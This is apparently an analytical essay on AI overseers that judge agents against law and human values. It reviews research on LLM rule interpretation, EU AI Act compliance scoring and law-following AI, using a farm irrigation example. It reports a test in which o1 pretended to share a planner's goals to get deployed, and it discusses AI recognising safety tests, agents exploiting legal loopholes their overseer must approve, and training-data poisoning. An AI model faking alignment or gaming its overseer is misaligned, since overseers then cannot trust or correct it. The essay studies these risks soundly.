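Judges have long used canons of interpretation, which are rules of thumb for reading legal texts. He et al. adapted ten of them from a handbook by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner into instructions for a model. One canon is to treat a list as complete and anything missing from it as deliberately excluded. Another is to assume that every word adds something. They also wrote two more general instructions, to follow the plain words or to serve the rule's purpose. All five model judges received the same instruction, one at a time.

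The table gives the average entropy for the five most contested rules, first without any instruction and then with the instructions that produced the least and the most disagreement.

| What the rule requires of a reply | No instruction | Least disagreement | Most disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise equality and fair treatment | 0.81 | 0.55 (lists are complete) | 0.79 (plain words) |
| Show a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (every word adds something) | 0.71 (three canons tied) |
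| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (lists are complete) | 0.67 (do not extend the rule to cases it omits) |
| Minimise unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (serve the purpose, or reconcile the parts) | 0.55 (lists are complete) |
| Show caution and conservative judgement | 0.56 | 0.42 (reconcile the parts) | 0.57 (same word, same meaning) |

Most instructions helped, but none worked best for every rule. Treating lists as complete was the most useful instruction for the equality rule and the least useful for the rule about assumptions. Even the best results leave a lot of disagreement. A builder who picks whichever instruction produces the most agreement may also be picking the wrong reading. For example, the equality rule contains a list of rights, but nothing suggests its drafters meant the list to be complete.

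Restricting the set of acceptable interpretations can increase disagreement, although He et al. argue that in theory it cannot. Suppose ten of twelve interpreters approve an action and two object. If a builder keeps only four interpreters, including both objectors, entropy (the measure of disagreement) rises from 0.65 to 1. The data better fit He et al.'s more modest claim that such restrictions help on average.

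### Redrafting the rule

Their other remedy changes the rule itself, much as an agency writes detailed regulations under a vague statute. A single Qwen model simulated twelve interpreters by judging under each of the twelve instructions in turn. The researchers picked the five rules on which these interpreters disagreed most and collected conversations with an entropy of at least 0.9, meaning that at least four of the twelve disagreed with the rest. A smaller Qwen model then proposed new wordings for the rules.

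They tried two ways of producing these. In one, the smaller model saw three difficult conversations and wrote ten candidate versions per round, for up to ten rounds, and the version with the lowest entropy went forward. In the other, they trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, with a reward weighted 80% toward agreement among the interpreters and 20% toward staying close to the original text.

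For the five rules, He and colleagues selected new wordings that had low entropy and preserved the meaning. Seven people had compared the old and new wordings, and for each selected version most of them found no substantial change in meaning. On 5,000 new conversations, the selected versions reduced the rules' average entropy from between 0.27 and 0.41 to between 0.02 and 0.10.

The wording of the rules gives some reason to doubt that. One rule required a chatbot to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, while its replacement only forbids replies that "promote or condone" them. A neutral answer to a question about medieval torture might break the original rule but would satisfy the new one. The rules on privacy and freedom of thought changed in the same way, from a duty to respect certain rights to a ban on infringing them. Much of the new agreement may therefore come from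 weaker duties, since almost any reply on an unrelated topic, such as cooking, complies with a ban on condoning torture.

Without the penalty for straying from the text, the results could be absurd. For example, the prompting method turned a rule about minimising long-term risks for humanity into a requirement that each reply contain an original song or rhyme promoting safety and good behaviour. This requirement is easy to check, and it presumably suited a few of the example conversations.

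The same thing could happen with the water statute in the farm example. "Pump no more than last year" would produce near-perfect agreement among interpreters, but it is not what the legislature wrote. Unlike a company writing rules for its own chatbot, the builder of an overseer has no authority to redraft a statute, so a suggested redraft is useful mainly as advice to a legislature or regulator.

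The results show that testing an overseer with a single model can make a contested rule look clear. When the Qwen judge applied the equality rule under different canons, its verdicts hardly changed. Their entropy was at most 0.03, the most stable result for any of the 56 rules. Yet the same rule was the most contested across the panel of five models.

All five judge models predate 2026 and are small by current standards, so the exact figures probably do not apply to the models a builder would use now. More capable models would avoid disagreements caused by careless reading, but they might still disagree where a rule is vague, as capable human judges do.

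### Models in the judge's seat

In 2024, Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit wrote a separate opinion asking why judges could not use ChatGPT to find the ordinary meaning of words. The case, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, raised the question of whether installing an in-ground trampoline is "landscaping". Kieffaber (2026) credits Newsom as the first federal judge bold enough to put the idea in writing. The idea is attractive because a model is trained on an enormous amount of ordinary writing, whereas a judge with a dictionary still has to choose a definition.

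Critics doubt that consulting a model removes subjective choice from legal interpretation. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen argue against the claim that models supply empirical evidence of what a legal text means and so leave less to a judge's subjective choices. Coan and Surden (2025) compare the apparent neutrality of models' legal analysis to legal formalists' dream, dating back to Jeremy Bentham, of removing human subjectivity from judging. The experiments by He and colleagues support the critics on this point, since the judges in them showed interpretive leanings even without instructions.

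Outsiders may also be able to influence what a model treats as ordinary. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* reports a panellist's account of research at Google, in which spending as little as $60 on expired web domains, or editing Wikipedia entries in Slovak, was enough to plant false information in models' training data. Few people would do this over a trampoline, but a large water user might well want to influence what an overseer takes "reasonable" to mean.

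In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran tested how OpenAI's GPT-4o decides a whole case by repeating an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. The subjects decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The experimenters varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent, which gave four versions.

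Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the human judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students in the same experiment behaved like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried and failed to prompt the model into deciding more like the judges. They concluded that it was a formalist, a judge who sticks to the legal materials.

It is not obvious which pattern an overseer should have. Posner and Saran point out that few people would consider the students qualified to be judges, and that legal scholars have argued for centuries over whether following the law more closely makes a better judge. Indifference to sympathy seems mostly useful for checking an AI system, because a verdict on the pumping should not depend on how likeable the farmer is. But a judge's sympathy can also be a sign that a rule fits a case badly, which was Fuller's point about the sleeping passenger.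 The experiment also covers only one case and a model from 2024, and its legal materials included precedents with a clear direction, which an overseer working on "reasonable use" may not have.

Another experiment compared a GPT model with human judges on choice of law, the rules that determine which place's law governs a dispute. The judges followed the law somewhat more often when it was a rule than when it was a standard, though the difference was not statistically significant. The GPT model made no errors in either case. This is encouraging evidence that a model can find the applicable law, even when it has to apply a standard. However, the experimenters could count errors only because they had an answer they regarded as legally correct. The questions were fairly technical ones about jurisdiction, and deciding what is fair between neighbours may be different.

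### Checking documents against a law

Much of an overseer's legal work would be more routine than deciding appeals. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, providers of high-risk AI systems must assess whether a system complies before selling it. This work is estimated to take up to two and a half days and cost about €7,500 per system, so companies have good reason to want a model to do it.

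*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely models match legal experts on this task. Companies rarely publish their compliance documents, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts about fictional systems for uses such as exam proctoring and credit scoring. They steered about two thirds of the excerpts towards a violation. Each excerpt dealt with one article of the Act, such as those on risk management, record keeping or human oversight.

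Six people with legal training, including students and qualified lawyers, scored the excerpts for probability of compliance, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), with three people scoring each excerpt. Ten models then scored the same excerpts, and the researchers compared each model's score with the median of the three human scores. They measured agreement using a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large differences more heavily than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

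Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.863, and came within one point of the median on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts. GPT-5 was close behind at 0.849. OpenAI's o3-mini had the lowest, 0.624, mainly because it was lenient. It scored higher than the experts on 54.2% of the excerpts and lower on only 1.7%. An overseer with that tendency would let many violations through. GPT-4o was also lenient, and telling it to be "harsh" and "critical" reduced the bias but worsened its agreement with the experts on every other measure. All ten models date from 2024 or 2025.

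These are good results, though the task was simpler than a real assessment. Every model received the relevant article with the excerpt, so none had to find the applicable law. Real assessors also question staff and can inspect the system. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could write their documents to please an AI assessor. Even without trickery, a document can describe human oversight that nobody carries out. Relying on an irrigation agent to report its own water use has the same weakness.

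*An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) describes a more recent system, ComplianceAgent, which checks French-language texts against thirteen legal instruments that apply in Canada and Quebec, from the United Nations Charter to the by-laws of the city of Trois-Rivières. It uses gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. As one step in a larger process, the model scores a text from 0 to 1, and the system flags anything at or below 0.80. The system also flags a text if the model fails to return a usable score, which may cause a false alarm but avoids missing a violation.

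The researchers tested the system on fifteen short texts. Five conformed to the law, five contained one violation and five contained several. The conforming texts scored between 0.90 and 0.98 and the others between 0 and 0.05, so the system classified all fifteen correctly. Because there were so few texts, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 80% to 100%.

The researchers also scored three of the texts five times each, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.03. A conforming text varied the most, scoring either 0.88 or 0.95.

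Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault acknowledge that their test was easy. In one violating text, an imaginary state announces a total embargo on medicine exports, including essential medicines for civilians. In one of the conforming texts, another state pledges to cut its emissions under the Paris Agreement, which is one of the thirteen instruments. A model might sort such texts correctly without consulting any law, and this one consulted very little. Before scoring anything, the system selects the three passages, out of 847, that best match the question "what are the key points of this document?" and summarizes them. It then supplies this summary for every text, whether the text concerns medicines or personal data. The researchers did not run the test without the summary, so they cannot tell whether it helped.

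No text in the test was partly compliant or ambiguous. No score fell between 0.05 and 0.88, so any threshold from 0.05 to 0.85 would have given the same perfect result. Scores in the middle would matter most for the farm, where the pumping might be reasonable in June and unreasonable by September.

ComplianceAgent can also rewrite a failing text up to three times before referring it to a person. The researchers have not yet evaluated the rewriting. It may be useful for a badly worded privacy policy, but an embargoed announcement is still under embargo even if a rewritten version passes.

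### When the experts disagree

A model can be consistent without agreeing with experts. Agreement with experts is better evidence than consistency, but it depends on the experts sharing a view. The experts in AIReg-Bench often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and Marino and colleagues consider this too low for strong conclusions. Two of the six experts accounted for much of the disagreement, one consistently strict and the other lenient. Removing both would have raised the figure to 0.786, but the researchers kept them because they did not want to discard data after seeing the results.

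Gemini's 0.863 and the experts' 0.651 are different statistics, so they don't show that the model is a better lawyer. Gemini's comparison was easier because it was with the experts' median, which smooths out individual quirks, while the experts' figure reflects every difference among them.

The three experts disagreed most about an excerpt on the risk management of a credit scoring system, which they scored 1, 5 and 5. The median is 5, so a model that also answered 5 would have earned full marks, even though one expert thought the system very probably broke the law. That expert may have misread the excerpt, or the other two may have missed something. Neither the scores nor a model's agreement with the median can settle which.

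Later court decisions might settle whether the models' verdicts were right. No court had interpreted the relevant parts of the AI Act when the experts did their marking, and the technical standards that should make its duties more concrete were still unfinished. Researchers could keep the verdicts and compare them with later rulings. To test how well a model can anticipate courts on older laws, they could give it only the material available before a decision and ask it to predict the outcome, provided that the decision was not in its training data.

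Whether the prediction is also the correct legal answer depends on the dispute between Hart and Fuller. On Hart's view, a case in the penumbra may have no correct answer until a court chooses one, so an overseer would have no basis for a confident verdict before then. On a view closer to Fuller's, the law's purpose may already favour one side, and an expert who overlooks that purpose is mistaken.

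On either view, it makes sense to give the farm's owner more than one reading. Suppose the overseer asks several models about the extra pumping, using different canons of interpretation, and gets seven verdicts that the use is reasonable and five that it is not. The owner can then see that a neighbour's lawyer could find a respectable argument against the pumping, which a single verdict would have hidden. Unanimity is harder to interpret, because all twelve readings might rest on the everyday meaning of "reasonable use" in a state whose courts have given the phrase a technical meaning.

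## Whether the law can stand in for human values

An overseer that interpreted the law as well as a good judge could determine only whether the extra pumping was lawful, but the owner and the neighbours care about more than that. Several writers nevertheless want AI systems to treat the law as the main statement of what people value, mostly because they think the alternatives are worse.

### The case for law

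In *Law Informs Code*, Nay (2023) argues that developers should align AI with "democratically endorsed law". He compares law with other proposed sources of values, such as surveys, human labels of "ethical" situations, and (most commonly) the developers' own beliefs. These sources record opinions but have no authoritative way to combine conflicting ones into one answer. Legislatures do this by voting, and courts can settle disagreements about what the resulting law means, so there is eventually an official answer to compare with an AI system's verdict. Nay accepts that law partly reflects who has held political power, but still considers it the most legitimate source available.

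Kolt and colleagues add that courts have tested the law in real disputes. A legal standard may come with decades of decisions and the reasons for them, whereas a developer's principle such as "uphold fairness" comes with a few short scenarios. Legislatures also revise the law through an existing process, so nobody has to invent a way to update the overseer's values. Engineers still have to get each change into the system.

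Johnston (2023), in *A Case for AI Safety via Law*, stresses that people can read the law, calling it a "white box" in contrast to AI systems and human minds, whose workings are mostly hidden. He also goes further than the others, treating democratic law and "consensus ethics" as essentially equivalent because people negotiate both. This is hard to accept. Johnston himself notes that equality and justice have only recently begun to apply to everyone in liberal societies, and the laws that excluded people were also written down, tested in court and revised. He also defines law very broadly, to include contracts, household rules and even the rules of games. That makes the equivalence more plausible, but an overseer would then have to learn rules that no legislature has written down, such as those of each household.

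The argument from legitimacy is better, but it supports a narrower conclusion. Someone who loses a fair vote has a reason to obey the result even if they don't share the values behind it. A legitimate law therefore gives an overseer good grounds for stopping an action on the public's behalf, but it is weaker evidence of what any particular person wants.

### Umpire and coach

In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) says that earlier writers mostly saw law as an umpire that identifies when an AI system misbehaves. He wants developers to use it as a coach too, by treating it as a collection of solutions that AI systems can learn from.

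In his example, someone asks ChatGPT to book a room at the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on 30 May 2027. The Indianapolis 500 motor race is on that day, and the best available hotel charges $1,000. Law as an umpire forbids ChatGPT from hacking the booking system or blackmailing the hotelier, but doesn't help it choose between the expensive room and a cheaper one in neighbouring Indianapolis. The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, is more useful. It requires loyalty, so ChatGPT should not choose a worse room because it earns OpenAI a larger commission. An agent who notices that an instruction has two plausible meanings should also ordinarily ask before acting. American law doesn't treat AI systems as legal agents, but developers can still borrow these duties.

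An overseer mostly judges whether an agent has broken the rules, but guidance on how to act well gives it more to check. For example, it could check whether an irrigation agent recommended a particular pump because the farm needs it or because the agent's developer sells it. The farm's owner may want to know this even if the recommendation is legal.

Boeglin also argues that law suits machine learning because there are many decided cases to learn from and lawyers agree about legality more than people agree about ethics. As evidence of agreement among lawyers, he cites a report that American appeals courts affirm over 90% of district court decisions. That figure probably overstates how much lawyers agree, since appeals courts often defer to the trial judge, and the experts who scored compliance with the EU's AI Act agreed much less. His comparison with ethics is still fair, because ethics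 has no similar body of authoritative decisions.

### Law-following AI

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) discuss AI agents that can do computer-based work as competently as human experts, and so could also use a computer to commit crimes. They want developers to design these agents to obey the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a commentary on the proposal, explains that agents should refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people they work for.

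The proposal draws on human employment, where an employee must obey the law whatever the employer orders. This makes it harder for employers to profit from harming others through their staff. An AI agent that obeyed every order would remove this obstacle. In a Lawfare podcast, O'Keefe calls agents that are perfectly loyal and willing to break the law "AI henchmen". O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, are especially worried about governments. An official who gives an illegal order usually needs subordinates to carry it out, and some of them may refuse. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan therefore want proof that AI agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before anyone entrusts them with government power.

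Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni predicted in 1994 that society would reject unsafe agents unless there were credible means of making them safe, but *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes that this has not happened.

Many laws apply only to people and organisations, so a law-following agent needs a way to decide which of them to follow. Kolt and colleagues suggest that it could follow the rules that would apply if it were human. For example, a marketing system should avoid fraud whether or not fraud law covers software. Recent statutes in California and New York similarly refer to AI conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it.

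In 2022, O'Keefe proposed a procedure, which Boeglin reproduces, for cases where an AI system is unsure whether an action is legal. The system refuses to do anything clearly illegal. If an action may be illegal, it gives all the relevant information to a counsellor, who may be a person or another AI system, and asks what legal consequences to expect. It then weighs those consequences against the benefit to its user. An overseer could act as the counsellor, but the system would still count harm to others only as far as a court would penalise it. If the crop is worth much more than the likely fine, the system goes ahead with the pumping despite the neighbours' losses. Some companies already treat fines as a business cost in this way.

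### Harms that no law covers

Plenty of harmful conduct is legal, and Boeglin gives the example of hate speech, which is generally legal in the United States. Kolt and colleagues answer that an AI system should at least obey the law, and that developers can add further requirements. Boeglin suggests several ways to fill the gaps in the law, such as looking for the moral principles behind it, adopting a separate ethical theory or referring the question to a person. He thinks the gaps are manageable because most AI systems will act for somebody, whose own values can guide them.

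Using the law as a lower bound and otherwise deferring to the values of the person giving the order works for hotel rooms, where that person bears most of the consequences. It works less well for groundwater. In a state that lets landowners pump without limit, the law gives neighbours almost no protection, and deferring to the landowner's values leaves the neighbours' interests unrepresented.

Calling law a lower bound also answers only some of the objections to relying on it. The claim amounts to this:

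```
acceptable actions ⊆ lawful actions
```

The symbol means that every acceptable action is lawful, though some lawful actions may be unacceptable. An overseer that checked only the law would miss those unacceptable actions, and builders could add more checks to catch them. But if some acceptable actions are unlawful, the claim is false, and more checks won't help because each one can only forbid more actions. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that strict compliance can sometimes be unjust or harmful, so the lower bound is a rule of thumb.

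### Unjust laws

Kolt and colleagues say that a properly aligned system would not obey laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find other cases harder, such as a tax law that harms a minority with too little political power to change it. If AI systems could choose which laws to follow, the law would no longer apply equally to everyone. As one answer, they consider having AI systems uphold international human rights even when national law violates them. This would help in extreme cases, but human rights are mostly standards, and the model judges in the experiments on interpretation disagreed most about a rule on equality and related rights.

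Mick Ashby's plan for ethics modules would have lawmakers settle ethical questions beforehand and leave it to them to change an unjust law. Boeglin similarly argues that people should reform a flawed law for everyone, and he sees no reason for machines to follow different rules from ours.

However, people can break a law while they wait for its reform, and sometimes they should. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 made it a federal offence to hide people escaping from slavery. An overseer that reported every illegal act in a household would have reported anyone who hid them. An overseer that only kept the household's machines within the law would have done less damage, although it would still have stopped those machines from helping. The danger of unjust laws is therefore a good reason to let overseers police only AI systems, not people.

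### The cost of perfect enforcement

Even just laws can cause trouble if machines follow them perfectly. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a car that won't break the speed limit in a medical emergency. The defence of necessity may excuse such speeding, so an overseer that understood the defence could allow it. However, the overseer would have to decide before any court did.

Another problem is the number of laws. Boeglin says that the United States has hundreds of thousands of laws and regulatory provisions, more than anybody could obey. He would have AI systems focus on serious risks of breaking laws that carry meaningful penalties and that authorities regularly enforce. Borrowing terms from the computer scientist Henry Prakken, he calls such a system "rule-guided" but not "rule-governed".

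This would keep an overseer from raising constant false alarms, but it makes the specification depend on enforcement budgets. If the water authority can't afford inspectors, the overseer would pay less attention to illegal pumping just when the neighbours most need it. The approach also weakens the argument from legitimacy, because the legislators who voted for the pumping limit may never have voted to let it be ignored. They could avoid this by stating how tolerant machines should be, though they would have to do so for a great many laws.

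### Laws written for people

Conduct that is harmless when one person does it may be harmful when AI systems do it very fast or in large numbers. For example, competition law generally forbids sellers from agreeing on prices, but pricing programs might learn to keep prices high without communicating, and so without any agreement in the legal sense. An overseer checking one of these programs against the law might find nothing wrong.

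Kolt and colleagues are fairly optimistic that law can adapt, since it has managed to govern multinational corporations and government bureaucracies. They also suggest that making AI systems follow laws meant for humans could slow them down enough for people to monitor them. This seems plausible where the law requires a permit or a waiting period, but pricing software needs neither. AI systems might help legislators find and close loopholes faster, but they would then be helping to write the rules that govern them. Kolt and colleagues compare this to companies taking control of their own regulators.

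Concepts such as intent raise a different problem. Many crimes require a guilty state of mind, which Boeglin thinks AI systems probably can't have, but he argues that they can still learn from criminal law which conduct to avoid. If the irrigation agent gives the water authority a false figure, the overseer can check whether the agent's records contained the right one. It could also block every false figure, including honest mistakes that the law of fraud would excuse. This does little harm if the agent only has to correct the figure, but it would be unfair if the overseer also reported the farmer for fraud.

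Other legal concepts exist because of human weaknesses that machines may not share. Human agents must avoid conflicts of interest because they might be tempted to put themselves first, but an AI system need not want anything for itself. Boeglin replies that the system's developer may have selfish interests and could build them into it in ways that are hard to detect. The rule against conflicts of interest would therefore still be useful.

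### When the owner's values conflict with the law

The Etzionis' division between legally enforced and personal values is harder to apply than it seems, even if the law always takes precedence when the two conflict. The law also determines which values are left to personal choice, and this varies from place to place. The Etzionis treat organ donation as a personal choice, but in Wales and Spain the law presumes that adults consent unless they have objected. A person's silence therefore has a different legal effect there than in a country where donors must sign up.

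The law sometimes makes exemptions for personal values, for example by allowing doctors to refuse to perform abortions. An overseer can apply such an exemption like any other legal rule. Conflicts are harder when there is no exemption. Suppose a drought order forbids the farm to fill its pond, but the owner feels morally obliged to give wild animals water. A law-following irrigation agent would refuse to open the valve, and the overseer would stop it if it tried. The owner could still carry buckets of water to the pond and risk a fine.

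It may be reasonable to draw the line there, with machines obeying the law and people still able to break it and face the consequences. But this works only if people can act without the machines. If the owner can get water only through the irrigation system, its refusal amounts to perfect enforcement. In *Keeping AI Legal*, Etzioni and Etzioni ask whether users should be able to override AI programs, and connect the question to protecting the legal order. An override would let the owner fill the pond, but also let a less scrupulous owner drain the aquifer.

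### Understanding the law and caring about it

Nay's argument is mainly about helping AI systems understand what people want. Critics object that a very capable system would understand this and the law anyway, and that the danger is that it would not care. For example, it might know that bribery is illegal and conclude only that it should bribe people discreetly. Defenders of Nay's approach concede that making a system care may be the hardest part, but reply that developers also have the unsolved problem of specifying what it should care about.

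Legal theorists have long drawn a similar distinction among people. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares about the law only because he wants to avoid its penalties. Hart contrasted such people with those who take an "internal point of view" and accept the law as a standard for their own conduct. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers might give AI systems something like this internal view. Otherwise, systems might comply with the wording of laws while defeating their purpose, perhaps by exploiting "legal zero-days", or previously unnoticed flaws in the law.

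Boeglin describes a test that shows a model can understand values without caring about them. Before OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, researchers told the model to maximise economic growth "at all cost". They then asked it to submit a development proposal to a fictional city planner who valued sustainability most. The model decided to pretend that it shared the planner's goals so that it would be deployed and could pursue growth. It understood the planner's values well enough to imitate them. The instruction practically invited this behaviour, so the test shows that it is possible but not how common it is.

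A separate overseer reduces the need for the operational system to care about the law. The irrigation agent can be indifferent to it, as long as the overseer recognises illegal plans and can stop them. Boeglin allows for this arrangement because he counts even a misaligned AI system as under control if its surroundings adequately limit the risk. It may also be easier to train an overseer to care about the right thing, because its builders can reward it for accurate verdicts rather than for a larger harvest.

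An overseer that understands the law perfectly might still let illegal plans through because of its own motives. Its builders can test it on cases with known answers, but Kolt and colleagues note that AI systems sometimes recognise safety tests, so good results may not show how the overseer behaves outside them. If the builders use the same model for the overseer and the irrigation agent, the overseer may share whatever flaw made the agent dangerous.

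Separating the two systems also makes gaps in the law more important. An agent that accepted the purpose of a pumping limit might leave a loophole alone, but an indifferent one would have good reason to look for plans that its overseer must approve. If the law capped the water drawn from each well, the agent might propose drilling a second well. An overseer that followed the law's wording would have to allow it, while one that considered the law's purpose might object. Neither overseer could learn from the water law whether the owner, who had asked only for a healthy farm, wanted a second well.

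## Interpreting imprecise human goals

The instruction "keep the farm healthy" doesn't specify whether to drill a second well or how much water to pump. Suppose the irrigation agent pumps 300 cubic metres a day and proposes raising this to 450 for the rest of a dry summer, which state law allows. The overseer still has to decide whether the owner would want the increase. The table lists five readings of the instruction, with invented figures for how much the agent should pump under each.

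| What "healthy" refers to | Reasoning | Cubic metres a day |
|---|---|---|
| This year's crop | Every field gets as much water as it can use | 450 |
| The farm's finances | Pumping the last 70 cubic metres costs more than the extra crop would earn | 380 |
| The orchard | Trees take years to replace, so they get water and some of the vegetables go without | 260 |
| The soil | The well water is slightly salty, and using more of it leaves more salt in the ground | 220 |
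| The farm in twenty years | The farm takes only its share of what the aquifer regains in an average year | 150 |

Better forecasts would make these figures more accurate but would not help the overseer choose a row. Two overseers that agreed on every fact about the crop, the soil and the aquifer could still give opposite verdicts on the 450. The goal underdetermines the action, in that several incompatible actions fit it.

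The overseer could ask the owner, and for a second well it probably should. But the owner may never have weighed this year's vegetables against the state of the water table twenty years from now, and may reply "whatever is sensible". The agent also makes many smaller decisions like this every day, and an overseer that asked about all of them would create more work than the agent saves. The overseer therefore needs another way to work out what the instruction leaves out.

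### Contracts with gaps

People who hire other people have the same problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the goal a designer gives an AI system to a contract. Economists call a contract complete if it settles what each party owes in every possible situation. Real contracts almost never do this. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties probably don't mean it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

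Some gaps in contracts exist because nobody thought of the situation, and others because working out and drafting the extra terms would cost too much. Parties omit some terms because no court could check the facts they depend on. They may also leave a gap deliberately, expecting to renegotiate or to have a judge fill it once more is known. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart to each of these reasons in the design of AI goals. They conclude that misspecified goals are routine and largely unavoidable, even for careful engineers.

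An example from earlier research on AI accidents helps show how people cope with imprecise goals. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. Later, someone puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on boxes. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase. She knows that her employer could charge her for breaking it or fire her, and she would probably feel embarrassed. The laws and customs around her add an implied term about vases to her contract.

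Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that programming these customs into the robot is as impossible as writing a complete contract, because customs depend so much on context. If the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase, though the patients may care a great deal if it is sacred to them. The robot would need the worker's ability to predict what the community would condemn, whatever its customs.

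They did not test this conjecture, but it fits the farm fairly well. A newly hired manager told to keep the farm healthy would know not to dry up the neighbours' wells, and would ask before paying for a new well. An overseer that could read local customs would know this too. However, customs give less guidance on how the owner should trade off the orchard against the vegetables. The neighbours would probably not criticise either 260 or 380 cubic metres, so the choice depends on what this owner wants.

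### Defining harm in logic

One way to fill in what an imprecise goal leaves out is to list, in formal logic, the conditions an agent must not disturb. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) does this for planning programs, which search for a sequence of actions that achieves a goal. In one example of the problem, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and it deletes irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up.

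They defined two types of constraint, where C stands for any condition:

```
dont-disturb(C):  if C was true before the plan began,
                  it must still be true after every action

restore(C):       if C was true before the plan began,
                  it must be true again when the plan ends,
                  unless the goal requires C to be false
```

For the disk, the user could write a "dont-disturb" constraint that every file is either on backup tape or still on the disk. A "restore" constraint could require the agent to recompress any files it had to open. The dont-disturb constraint takes priority over the user's orders, so the agent must refuse a goal that it can achieve only by destroying files. The restore constraint has lower priority than orders, because Weld and Etzioni thought tidiness should matter less than doing the job.

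Before the planner adds an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. If deleting a file would violate the backup constraint, the planner has four options. It can disavow the problem if the supposed damage was already there at the start, for example because the file did not exist. It can confront the problem by preventing the circumstances in which the action does harm, but that does not work here because deletion always removes a file. It can evade the problem by copying the file to tape first. Otherwise it must refuse the action and look for another way to free up space. The comparison is quick, but finding a safe plan may take much longer.

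Both constraints measure harm against the state of the world when the agent receives its order. If a file that should be private is already public, the agent doesn't have to make it private. Measuring harm this way guarantees that the constraints never contradict each other, since an agent that changed nothing would satisfy them all.

For the farm, an overseer might enforce the constraint that every well on the aquifer must keep usable water. If a neighbour's well has already failed, the constraint no longer protects it, and the agent is free to lower the water further. The constraint also doesn't prevent the gradual decline before a well fails. An overseer could enforce a minimum water level instead, but someone would have to choose the level, which means deciding how much harm to accept.

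Weld and Etzioni also assumed that the agent knows everything relevant about the starting state, that its actions have predictable effects, and that nothing else changes the world. None of this is true of an aquifer, where rain and other farms' pumps also change the water level. They called relaxing these assumptions the most important open problem. They also acknowledged that their constraints cannot express trade-offs, giving the example of an omelette, which requires breaking some eggs but leaves the question of how many. They suggested telling the agent to use as little of a valuable resource as possible, but noted that it might then have to examine every possible plan to find the one that uses the least. Later researchers have proposed impact measures, which penalise large changes in general so that nobody has to list the things that matter.

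Near the end, the paper considers adding a name to each constraint so that an agent would also stop other people from violating it. Such an agent would be close to an overseer, and the paper anticipates several problems with it. The agent would not know what other people were trying to achieve, so it might tidy up while someone was still working. It might also neglect useful work to keep watching for dangers, and the paper guesses that users would find it extremely annoying. An overseer of AI systems can avoid part of this problem by requiring the operational system to submit its goal along with its plan, but it could still check only for harms that someone had thought to write down.

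### Inferring values from conduct

The Etzionis proposed ethics bots partly because they doubted that people could write down their values. In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, they recall rejecting both asking each user for ethical preferences and relying on what the community considers ethical. Users would face far too many questions, as they do with long menus of privacy settings. Opinion poll results depend on the wording and order of questions, and communities that agree on protecting the environment disagree about how much a car may pollute.

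An ethics bot infers a person's values from her conduct. If she buys recycled paper, drives a Prius and never buys foam cups, the bot infers that she values the environment and sets her car to buy cleaner fuel and to use the air conditioning only on hot days. The Etzionis saw a simple forerunner in Nest's thermostat, which tracked a household's habits for about a week and then set the temperature to suit them. They trusted conduct more than statements because the two often differ. For example, a man may say he attends church regularly when his records show that he usually plays golf during the service.

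But the golfer's records don't show what he values. He may not care about church, or he may believe he should go, and so be annoyed with himself every Sunday evening. An assistant that learned only from his conduct would keep booking tee times either way. The Etzionis' own examples include people who want help acting on values that their past conduct suggests they don't hold. One man learns from his bot that he has given less to charity than he thought, and tells his financial software to give more. Another person has the bot instruct the car in advance to ignore any attempt to use it for road rage.

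Values are hard to infer from behavior because behavior also depends on beliefs, habits, money and self-control, and different combinations of values and these other factors can produce the same record. Suppose the farm's owner has pumped heavily in each of the last ten dry summers. She may care mainly about the crop. She may care about the aquifer but wrongly believe that it refills every winter, or have needed a full harvest to repay a loan. Or she may never have looked at the meter. These explanations fit the record equally well, and more years of the same behavior would not distinguish them, but they have different implications for what she would want once she learned that the water table was falling.

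A bot could learn more by watching how people react to new information and to its own decisions. The Etzionis wanted users to be able to override their bots at any time, and an override can be informative. When the thermostat chose settings up to two degrees greener than the household's usual ones, many people rejected them. Those rejections are fairly good evidence about comfort, which people can judge within minutes. Overriding a limit on pumping is weaker evidence, because the owner may not find out for years whether she was wrong.

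An ethics bot also needs access to a person's purchases, donations and movements. The Etzionis replied that companies already hold much of this information and that nobody would have to use a bot. That reply is reasonable if the bot serves only its user, but if an overseer can also report what it finds, the user has good reason to withhold these records.

### Borrowing legal standards

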